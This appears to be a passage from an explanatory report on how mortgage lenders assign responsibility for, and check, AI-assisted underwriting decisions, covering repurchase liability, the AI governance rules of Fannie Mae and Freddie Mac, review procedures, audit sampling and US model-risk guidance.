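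The cost can be large. After ten payments at 6.5% interest, the borrower still owes about $337,000 of the original $340,000. If the lender buys the loan back and recovers $290,000 from the house after expenses, it loses $47,000. At a profit of $6,000 per good loan, it needs almost eight to make up the loss.

The lender may then claim against the vendor, but how much it recovers depends on their contract. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $24,000, the lender bears the other $23,000 even if the vendor admits that its tool caused the whole loss. The vendor has made no promise to Fannie Mae about the loan.

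The bus driver may also have a claim. Federal law requires a mortgage lender to determine, reasonably and in good faith, from verified information, that a borrower can repay. A borrower can use a violation as a defence against foreclosure. Lenders have legal protection for many standard loans, and one misread pay stub would not necessarily be a violation. But a lender that routinely accepted a tool's figures without checking them against the documents would be in a weaker position.

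Fannie Mae generally gives up most underwriting claims against a lender once the borrower has paid acceptably for 36 months, though it keeps others, such as those for fraud, for the life of the loan. It also offers the lender relief when DU's validation service has confirmed the borrower's income and the lender has met the conditions. A lender that used an outside vendor's tool instead would not get the same relief, even if the tool were just as accurate.

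A lender can face a repurchase demand only on a loan it made, so a lender that investigates employees only after a financial loss will review Omar's work but not Ruth's.

### Licensing and the search for a responsible person

Federal law already links most mortgage applications to a named person. Under the SAFE Act of 2008, someone who takes applications and negotiates loan terms for pay must generally hold a state licence or, if employed by a bank, register with a national system. The licence number on the loan documents lets a regulator trace the application to that person. But an underwriter employed by a lender generally does not need an individual licence under the Act, so the person who decides on the loan may have no licence for a regulator to revoke.

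An AI assistant that talks to applicants fits even less well into this system. Finkelstein (2026) writes in *Wither AI*, an article in the trade publication National Mortgage News, that the SAFE Act does not require AI loan officers to have licences, but that regulators still look for a responsible person under other laws. If a chatbot gave the nurse the wrong terms, the lender could not answer a complaint by showing that the chatbot needed no licence.

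Putting a loan officer's name on an automated conversation would identify a responsible person only on paper. Suppose an assistant handles 300 conversations a day under one officer's licence, and he reads 20 of them. The regulator can contact the officer, but he could not have prevented an error in the 280 conversations he didn't read. The lender chose this arrangement, so it should answer for it.

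### Freddie Mac's and Fannie Mae's AI rules

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have recently added rules on managing AI for lenders that sell them loans and for servicers, the companies that collect payments. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced a governance framework in sections 1302.2 and 1302.8 of its Guide, effective March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae's framework, Lender Letter LL-2026-04, took effect on August 6. According to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, a lender's ability to sell its loans now depends on meeting these requirements.

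Freddie Mac's rules are more detailed. Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, describes the main differences:

| Subject | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae, letter of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the policy | Senior management must approve it | A designated owner must review it at least annually |
| Testing | Regular internal and external audits, and monitoring for bias and declining performance | No specific audit or monitoring programme |
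| Security | Assess systems for specific kinds of attack | Follow Fannie Mae's separate security requirements |
| Division of work | Separate duties and document who is accountable | No specific requirement |
| Losses from AI | The lender must indemnify Freddie Mac | No indemnity clause in the letter |

The indemnity requires a lender to cover Freddie Mac's losses or liability arising from the lender's use of AI. It adds to representations and warranties, which concern the loan itself. For example, if an applicant sued Freddie Mac because a lender's AI assistant had mishandled her data, Freddie Mac could seek its costs from the lender even if it had never bought a defective loan. The lender would then have to recover what it could from the vendor.

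American Banker's *Freddie Mac updates selling guide to mandate AI policies* also reports that lenders are ultimately responsible for overseeing the risk, although they often leave this oversight to their technology vendors. One vendor told the publication that many lenders rely on vendors for security protocols. This may be sensible for a small lender without its own engineers, but the lender is still responsible.

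Separating duties could help prevent both invented errors. A manager who chose the extraction tool and also decides whether it works well enough has an incentive to overlook its mistakes. An auditor who did not choose it could compare its readings with a sample of pay stubs and student loan statements. This example only illustrates the principle, because Cooley's account does not specify exactly which jobs Freddie Mac requires lenders to separate.

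Under Fannie Mae's April letter, lenders must have policies for developing, using and maintaining AI that reflect their legal obligations and risk tolerance, and must share them with staff whose work involves AI. The policies must also "incorporate the characteristics of trustworthy and ethical AI/ML". The letter does not define those characteristics or AI. Lawyers quoted by HousingWire call Fannie Mae's approach principles-based, while Freddie Mac tells companies exactly what to build.

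The letter covers AI used by vendors and subcontractors as well as systems that the lender runs itself, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). The lender must manage these suppliers under standards "no less protective" than its own. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what AI it uses, why, and with what safeguards. It would struggle to answer if it had never asked its supplier how the extraction tool worked.

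The April letter requires an owner for the lender's policies but does not expressly require a person to review each AI recommendation. The owner might be an executive who has never opened a loan file, so naming her would not show that anyone had checked the nurse's student loan. Cooley's summary of Freddie Mac's rules does not mention a duty to review each case either, though the supplier interviewed by American Banker thought those rules would help lenders decide where a person should take over from automation.

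Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21, 2026. Its index, *Selling Policy Communications*, lists the date but doesn't describe the change. The April version did not require human review, but the updated one may, so a lender should read the current letter before writing its policy.

Lenders must also fully implement the new edition of Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement* by January 18, 2027. It has a new section on AI, which Fannie Mae now calls "super intelligence". The company says the new term does not change the scope or meaning of the requirements. The public summary mentions governance but does not specify whether the section requires human oversight, so lenders need to check the section itself.

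The edition it replaces, the *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement* (2025), listed 14 areas that a lender's security programme had to cover, and AI was not one of them. It required a senior executive to take responsibility for the programme, a corporate officer to attest each year that the programme met the requirements, and logs detailed enough to identify user access and system activity. After a bad approval, such logs might help a lender establish whether Omar had changed the overtime figure or accepted it.

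*August 6 Isn't The Finish Line* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026), by the president of the mortgage industry standards body MISMO, describes the Fannie Mae letter as a starting point for responsible governance. That seems fair, because the rules make it much harder for a lender to claim that its vendor is responsible for AI risk, but leave open how the lender should divide responsibility among its own staff.

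### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, warned about how organisations tend to divide responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. She argued that human operators can end up protecting the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

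One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. They received much of the blame, although the control room's design had misled them.

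Another example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the plane. Elish argues that blaming the pilots leaves out how automation affected their work. They had spent most of their careers supervising a system that flew the plane for them, then had to take over without warning in conditions they had rarely practised.

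An underwriter can be in a similar position. Ruth sees a number on the screen, with no warning that the tool misread the document. If she has decided thousands of files using accurate figures, she has had little practice at noticing a false one. When the nurse complains, the lender can easily find Ruth's signature, but it takes much longer to trace the error to the vendor's tool or to the manager who allowed four minutes for each file.

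Elish chose cases in which people at the controls took the blame, so her evidence shows how this can happen but not how often it does. Plane crashes and nuclear accidents also lead to public investigations, while a mistaken mortgage refusal usually goes unnoticed.

American mortgage law also puts most of the legal liability on the institution. Repurchase demands and claims over inaccurate adverse action notices go to the lender. In 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $1.2 billion after admitting that it had certified mortgages for government insurance that did not qualify for it. The government's case named one individual, a vice president who had worked on quality control, and none of the underwriters who had signed the loans. An underwriter in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, is therefore more likely to lose a bonus, a job or a good reputation than to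 be sued.

There is a good case for holding the person who signs off on a loan responsible for the decision. An engineer who puts her seal on a bridge design is responsible for it even if software did the calculations. Other people rely on the seal because she had the training to find a mistake and the right to withhold approval. If an underwriter could blame the software for anything she failed to check, Fannie Mae could not rely on her signature, and she would have less reason to check.

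This argument holds in Omar's case. He had the pay stub, the time to read it and a clear instruction to compare the figures, and he could have stopped the loan. The vendor's mistake does not excuse his, just as a forged document does not excuse an underwriter who never looked at it. His lender is also entitled to treat a skipped check more seriously than an honest misjudgment of a borderline case.

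The comparison with an engineer works much less well for Ruth. An engineer given four minutes to approve a bridge could refuse to seal the design, and her profession would support her, but Ruth has no comparable protection. She still has some responsibility. She should not certify that she compared the debts with the documents if she did not, and she should tell her manager that she cannot do the work in the time allowed. After that, a manager who keeps the four-minute limit has more control over the next error than she does.

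FHA's certifications have long reflected this difference. When TOTAL returned a Refer and an underwriter assessed the loan manually, she certified that she had personally reviewed the file and used due diligence. When TOTAL returned an Accept, a representative of the lender certified the integrity of the data instead. A private lender could likewise have its staff sign for the specific checks they carried out, rather than for the whole decision.

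The two views conflict most over lapses anyone might have made. Omar may have compared 400 pay stubs without finding an error before he skipped the one that was wrong. He could have checked it, but his lender should have expected some of its underwriters to stop checking. Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, which asks whether other qualified people would have done the same in the same conditions. The lender could give ten underwriters a normal day's files with a similar error in one of them. If eight miss it, the lender should change the job before it disciplines Omar, but if all ten find it, he bears much more of the responsibility.

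## Procedures for checking recommendations

Omar approved the bus driver's loan because he skipped one comparison. A lender can make such lapses less likely with a short series of checks that every underwriter does in the same order. The order matters because the later checks rely on the earlier ones. For example, an underwriter cannot tell how close a file is to the cutoff until she knows the income is right.

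### A five-step check for one file

1. Compare the figures the software used with the source documents, including income, debts, savings, property value and the borrower's own declarations. If a figure is wrong, correct it and run the file again.
2. Make sure the software can assess this kind of case and that no rule forbids the result.
3. Estimate how far the file is from the cutoff.
4. Look for relevant facts that the software did not have.
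5. Follow the recommendation, override it or escalate the file, and record why.

For step 3, an underwriter can roughly estimate how close a file is to Desktop Underwriter's (DU) threshold by leaving out the least certain item. If the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) or loan-to-value ratio (LTV) then exceeds a limit, the approval depends on that item, and she should spend more time on it.

To override a recommendation, the employee needs one of the five grounds described earlier and a document to support it. She should escalate the file if two documents conflict and she cannot find out which is right, or if she lacks the authority to act on the evidence. If she suspects fraud, she should stop the check immediately and escalate.

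The employee's record of a check can be short, but it should be detailed enough for a colleague to repeat the check. A note such as "Clinic pay matches June stub and two years of tax forms; followed DU run 3" is enough and takes less than a minute to write, whereas "Reviewed and approved" omits what the employee checked.

### Four worked files

If the tools have read everything correctly, the nurse's file is a routine approval. DU returns Approve/Eligible, and nothing puts the loan outside its scope. Her documents support monthly income of $7,500 from the hospital and $1,000 from the clinic, and monthly debts of $600. Her DTI is 40%. Without the clinic income it would be 45.3%, still below DU's maximum of 50%. The hospital confirms that she works there, and the title search and appraisal reveal no new problems. The underwriter follows the recommendation. An LTV of 85% may seem high for a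 first-time buyer, but DU has already taken both facts into account.

A self-employed electrician made a profit of $78,000 two years ago and $84,000 last year, but the extraction tool reads the second figure as $48,000. Lenders commonly average two years of self-employed income, so DU uses a monthly income of $5,250 instead of $6,750. His monthly payments, including the new mortgage, would be $2,800, so DU calculates his DTI as 53% and does not approve the loan. The underwriter opens his tax return at step 1 and finds the mistake. With the correct income, his DTI is 41%, and DU approves the loan on the second run.

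The bank employee still has to finish the check, because a self-employed person's profits can fall quickly. At step 4, she looks at the electrician's accounts for the current year, which show $62,000 for the first nine months, in line with last year. She follows the new recommendation, so this is a correction rather than an override. She should also report the misread figure, since the tool may be making the same mistake on other tax returns.

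A cook applies for an FHA-insured loan. His only debt is a store card he opened four months ago, so he has no credit score, and TOTAL returns Refer. If his loan officer treated that as a refusal, the cook would lose the loan for lack of evidence. The underwriter finds that the figures are right but that the software had very little data on him, so there is also no point in estimating how far he was from the cutoff. She collects 12 months of records for his rent, phone and car insurance, which show that he paid every bill on time. He earns $5,000 a month. His new housing payment would be $1,500 a month (30% of income), and his total monthly debt payments, including housing, would be $1,600 (32%). Both are within the limits of 31% and 43% that FHA reportedly sets for borrowers without a score.

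If the cook meets FHA's other manual rules, she approves the loan and records a low-side override based on his documented payments. If his landlord's records had shown three late payments in the past year, she could have refused him for that reason, and the bank would have had to state it in the adverse action notice.

A sales manager's file receives Approve/Eligible with a DTI of 33%. Her pay stubs show take-home pay of $4,100 twice a month, but her bank statements show deposits of only $2,600 from the employer. The underwriter stops at step 1. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a second account that receives the rest, so the underwriter records it without calling it fraud and passes the file to the lender's fraud specialists. They contact the employer using a number they found themselves. Until they finish, the underwriter does not correct the income or rerun the file.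 Lenders may have to report suspected fraud to the US Treasury, and federal law forbids them to tell the applicant about the report.

### Ways to organise the review

A lender also has to decide when the underwriter sees the recommendation, which files she sees and whether anyone else looks at them.

The bank could ask employees for a provisional judgment before showing them the system's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two others in an online experiment with 199 people, who chose ways to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance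 most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

An underwriter who dislikes a procedure may find a way around it, such as typing "approve" as her provisional judgment on every file. The procedure also adds an hour to her day if it takes an extra five minutes on each of 12 files.

Having people decide before they see the software's advice does not guarantee that they will keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided alone first, yet people still often gave up right answers when the software was wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in more than one step. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

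A mortgage lender could apply the idea to facts such as income instead of the risk of default. The underwriter would work out the electrician's income from his tax return before seeing the tool's figure, and the system would then show her that $84,000 and $48,000 do not match. This seems the most promising version for mortgages, though the experiments did not test it.

Adding a second reviewer often improves safety less than expected. If two underwriters each miss 40% of misread figures, independently of each other, only 16% of the errors get past both. But if the second knows that a colleague has approved the file and misses 80% of the errors the colleague missed, 32% get past both. The lender then bears the cost of a second review that reduces missed errors only from 40% to 32%.

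*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) used simulated flight tasks to test whether a second person reduces errors. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction, and as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Underwriters do not work side by side like a crew, so a second reviewer might do better by starting from the documents without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. A lender would probably limit second reviews to overrides, refusals and unusually large loans because of the cost.

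The best evidence on routing by risk, which gives some files more attention than others, comes from medicine. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening (Lång et al., 2023), software scored the risk on each scan. One radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores, whereas the control group had the standard two readings. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.1 in the control group, and the software group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists in the software group also saw the software's marks on the scans, so routing may not explain the whole improvement.

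A radiologist looks for the cancer that the software's score is meant to predict, but an underwriter mostly looks for false information, and a file that contains it can still have an excellent score. With a 33% DTI, the sales manager's file would have gone to the quickest review. A lender should therefore also route files by signs that the data may be wrong, such as conflicting documents, income that the validation service could not confirm, or little credit history.

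Some systems refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer and decide the rest. Suppose the lender with the 6% cutoff has a group of borrowers whose risk the model estimates at exactly 6%, but half actually have a 3% risk and half 9%. Approving all of them earns nothing on average. If a reviewer could tell the two halves apart, the lender could approve only the safer half and earn $3,000 on each of those loans, or an average of $1,500 per file reviewed. That would easily pay for a review costing $150. Far from the cutoff, such a review would rarely change the decision.

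In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a doctor. On past British breast scans, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual readings without missing more cancers, and would have reduced doctors' workload by 66%. The researchers could calculate this because they knew the correct diagnoses, but a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

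A lender could begin by having an employee review every file whose estimated probability of default is close to the cutoff. Tiwari's prototype for consumer loans predicts default at 23% or more. Its probabilities were still wrong by about 6 points on average after correction, so a lender using it might send every file between 17% and 29% to an employee. Tiwari leaves the final decision to a human reviewer, but none of his seven research questions covers whether a reviewer decides better with the tool.

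The workloads below are invented. They assume 1,000 files a month and a normal review of 30 minutes.

| Design | Staff hours | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary review | 500 | Errors that match what the underwriter expects to see |
| Provisional judgment first, adding 5 minutes | 583 | Forged documents that convinced her at the start |
| Second full review of every file | 1,000 | Errors that look plausible to both reviewers |
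| Routing: 60 minutes for 200 files, 20 for the rest | 467 | False facts in files that look safe |
| Handover: 60 minutes for 200 files, none for the rest | 200 | False facts in the 800 files that nobody opens |

Handover is the cheapest design but suits mortgages poorly, because a model can be confident even when it has misread an applicant's income. A reasonable starting point would be to combine routing with having employees calculate income before they see the system's figure, and to have a second reviewer check overrides. The evidence for each part comes from other kinds of work, so the lender should test the combination on its own staff.

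### Monitoring overrides

An override code is a short label for the reason an underwriter departed from a recommendation. A lender needs one for each of the five grounds, and a separate field for whether the override was high-side or low-side. It should also count corrections like the electrician's separately, because recording them as overrides would make a fault in the tool look like disobedience by the underwriter.

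The codes that staff use to record why they overrode a recommendation are useful only if staff choose them honestly. If half of all overrides are coded "other", either the list of codes does not fit the work or staff are not using it properly. A reviewer should therefore compare some of the codes with the documents in the loan files.

A strict cap on the override rate can force an underwriter to approve a loan she has good reason to refuse. Suppose the cap is 3% a month, and she reaches it by the 20th and then learns that an applicant's employer is closing. She would have to approve the loan, though she could have refused it on the 1st. A cap can also hide how often underwriters disagree with the system, since they may avoid overrides by asking loan officers to withdraw or restructure applications.

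The same figure works better as a trigger for review. If underwriters override 3% of recommendations on average, someone with 200 files would be expected to make 6 overrides, though chance alone would usually produce anything from 2 to 11. A manager should review the files of an underwriter who makes 20 overrides, and also those of one who makes none. Making none would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. Either underwriter may have good reasons.

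After a few years, the lender can compare its low-side overrides with loans the system approved just inside the cutoff. The average approval is much safer, so it would be a poor comparison. Suppose 12 of 200 low-side overrides default, or 6%. If 5% of the borderline approvals defaulted, the underwriters chose almost as well as the system did near the cutoff, even if only 1% of all approvals defaulted. But with just 200 loans, the true default rate for the overrides could plausibly be from 3.5% to 10%, so the lender could not tell whether they were profitable.

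When an underwriter refuses an applicant the system recommended approving (a high-side override), there is no repayment record, so the lender needs other ways to check the decision. It can ask a second underwriter to decide a sample of these files again, with the first decision and the applicant's name hidden. It can also check whether the underwriter's stated reason was true. For example, if an underwriter refused someone because his employer was closing, the lender can check whether the employer is still open two years later. If it is, the refusal may still have been reasonable at the time.

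### Sampling files where everyone agreed

An audit that covers only overrides can miss most of an employee's errors. In the earlier example, Ruth was wrong on 16 of 100 files, and she had agreed with the software on 11 of those 16. An auditor who reviewed only her nine overrides would find the other five errors and miss these 11.

The lender therefore needs a random sample of agreed files, including refusals. If a share *e* of the files contain an error, the chance that one random file is clean is 1 − *e*, and the chance that *n* files are all clean is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

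chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 5% error rate, checking 59 files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance of finding none is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 0.05. With a 1% error rate, the same chance requires checking 299 files. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick approximation of 60 and 300 files.

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 70%, the sample has to grow:

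| True error rate | Files needed if the auditor recognises every error | Files needed if she recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |

An auditor who finds no errors in 59 files has good evidence that the error rate is below about 5%, which could still mean up to 50 errors in 1,000 files. The sample has to be random for this to hold. Files that a manager picks because they look suspicious may reveal more errors, but they can't be used to estimate how common errors are, so a lender should report the two kinds of audit separately.

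A lender that uses several extraction tools needs a separate sample for each one to know how each performs. If a tool misreads 20% of self-employed people's tax returns, and a sample of 59 files contains only three such returns, there is a 51% chance that the tool read all three correctly and the sample doesn't reveal the problem.

### Test files, training and workload

An audit finds errors after the decision, when the applicant may already have lost the house. To test whether underwriters would catch errors in time, the lender should mix the old files with planted errors suggested earlier into the day's work. It should also make sure that nobody funds these loans or sends letters to the original borrowers.

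Errors should be as rare in the test as they are in ordinary work. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a tax return is a different task, but a lender that gives an underwriter ten files with errors in five of them may overestimate how well he catches errors day to day. If he reviews 12 files a day and one in 50 is a test, he will see about 58 tests a year, enough to show a serious weakness.

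The lender should also include files that are sound despite unusual features, such as a musician's royalties or a large deposit with an innocent explanation. Otherwise an underwriter can score well by objecting to every file.

The lender should tell staff that it uses test files and promptly show them what they missed. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some checking was still incomplete. In the crew study by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems the automation had failed to flag. A lender's training should therefore include a file in which DU raises no warning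 and the underwriter has to find the undisclosed debt herself.

Test files can also help set a workload limit. The lender could compare the share of errors the same underwriters catch on days with 8, 12 and 16 files. If they catch 85% at 8 files, 80% at 12 and 50% at 16, the limit should be near 12. A manager who adds a step to the review has to lower the limit. An underwriter with six hours a day for files can review 12 at 30 minutes each, but only 10 at 35 minutes.

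Someone must also have the authority to suspend a tool. If an auditor finds that an extraction tool has misread the same box on three tax returns in a week, a supervisor should be able to switch it off for tax returns that afternoon and have staff enter the figures by hand, without waiting for approval from the manager who bought it. The lender then needs to find every file for which the tool read that box, including refused applications. The lender cannot repair DU, but it can suspend its own tools that feed DU and send doubtful files to manual underwriting.

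CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, based on unnamed sources, that examiners in June 2026 were asking banks how they used AI in lending and whether they had "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October regulators were also asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut down autonomous systems.

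### Testing reviewers over several months

Reviewers change as they get used to a tool. They may learn which of its errors to watch for, or they may stop checking. An experiment that lasts an hour cannot show this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the effects of repeated use. They define four effects for a trial to measure at a given date:

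- The global effect compares people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have always had it with people using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost it with people who have never had it.

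The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at different dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at different dates.

A bank could use this design to test an assistant that summarises loan files and recommends a decision. The bank would give its underwriters old files for which auditors had already established the right answer, so it would not have to wait for defaults. The invented results below are for week nine.

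| Underwriters in week nine | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the assistant | 80% |
| Use it for the first time | 90% |
| Have used it since week one | 86% |
| Used it until week eight, then lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is +10 percentage points and the habituation effect is −4, so the global effect is +6. The assistant still helps, but less than it did at first, perhaps because the underwriters check it less carefully. The skilling effect is −3 points, which suggests that they have lost some of their own ability. An ordinary trial comparing only the first and third rows would show the 6-point gain but neither decline.

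The bank should also run the assistant on every file, even when the underwriter cannot see the result, to compare the underwriters' accuracy with that of the assistant alone. If the assistant is right on 84% of the files, experienced underwriters who use it are 2 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone. If it is right on 90%, they are less accurate than the assistant alone, and the bank should consider limiting them to checking facts.

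A simpler trial would let each underwriter use the assistant on a random half of her files. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give biased results, because what she learns from the assisted files affects how she handles the others. For example, if working with the assistant has made her careless, she may do worse on the unassisted files too, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

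Their own design avoids this bias but can give less precise estimates, because it divides the underwriters into more groups. A bank with 12 underwriters would learn very little from it and might do better to join a trial with other lenders. The design also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial. That would be hard to guarantee for DU, which Fannie Mae may update several times a year, or for an assistant whose supplier changes the underlying language model. Wang and Baiocchi also note that many language-model tools fall outside the setting they analyse, though they expect the same concepts to apply. An assistant that gives one fixed recommendation for each file comes closest to that setting.

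### US guidance on model risk

From 2011 until April 17, 2026, the main US guidance on testing bank models was a document known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

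The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A model that predicts default clearly fits. A simple rule that rejects any DTI above 50% does not. The main practices they describe are:

| Practice | What it involves | Mortgage example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Check the design, data and assumptions, normally before first use | Test a new default model on loans it has not seen |
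| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with results | Check whether about 3% of loans with a 3% prediction default |
| Monitoring | Watch for changes in products, customers and markets | Test the model again after local layoffs |
| Effective challenge | Have independent experts question the model, with enough standing to get it changed | Let someone outside the sales team demand a correction |
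| Oversight of vendors' models | Learn how the model works and track its performance, even if the code is secret | Compare a bought-in model's predictions with the bank's own loans |

These practices are sensible, but the agencies do not require them. The agencies say banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although examiners can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

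The guidance also focuses more on the model than on the person who uses it. The agencies warn that a sound model can create high risk if people misuse it, and they recommend that users understand its limits. But a bank could thoroughly validate its model for predicting defaults without finding out whether Ruth can spot a misread student loan.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, the kind that writes text, or agentic AI, which can take actions, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore excludes a language-model assistant that summarises the nurse's file, though the agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to guide how it controls such tools. In April, the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

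The OCC has since addressed these tools in a separate framework for its examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced it on November 4, using the federal government's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions, among other uses, and bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than a powerful model that only drafts internal documents.

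The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes two forms of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone acts on it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put AI-assisted underwriting in the second-highest of four risk tiers and real-time credit decisions in the highest.

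A bank cannot safely claim the lower tier just because an employee signs each file. According to a law firm's analysis cited in PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the OCC warned that someone who merely clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that reviewers need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. It also reports the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough for tools whose answers vary or whose suppliers keep changing them. The bank therefore has good reason to repeat the test files after each update.

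According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework also includes procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions after a failure, as well as records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did. If an extraction tool had misread student loans for a month, a bank with such records could find and reconsider every applicant it had refused because of the error.

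Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to grade themselves against it. It also applies only to institutions the OCC supervises. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. Nonbank mortgage companies fall outside the federal guidance on model risk, so the AI rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may matter more for them.
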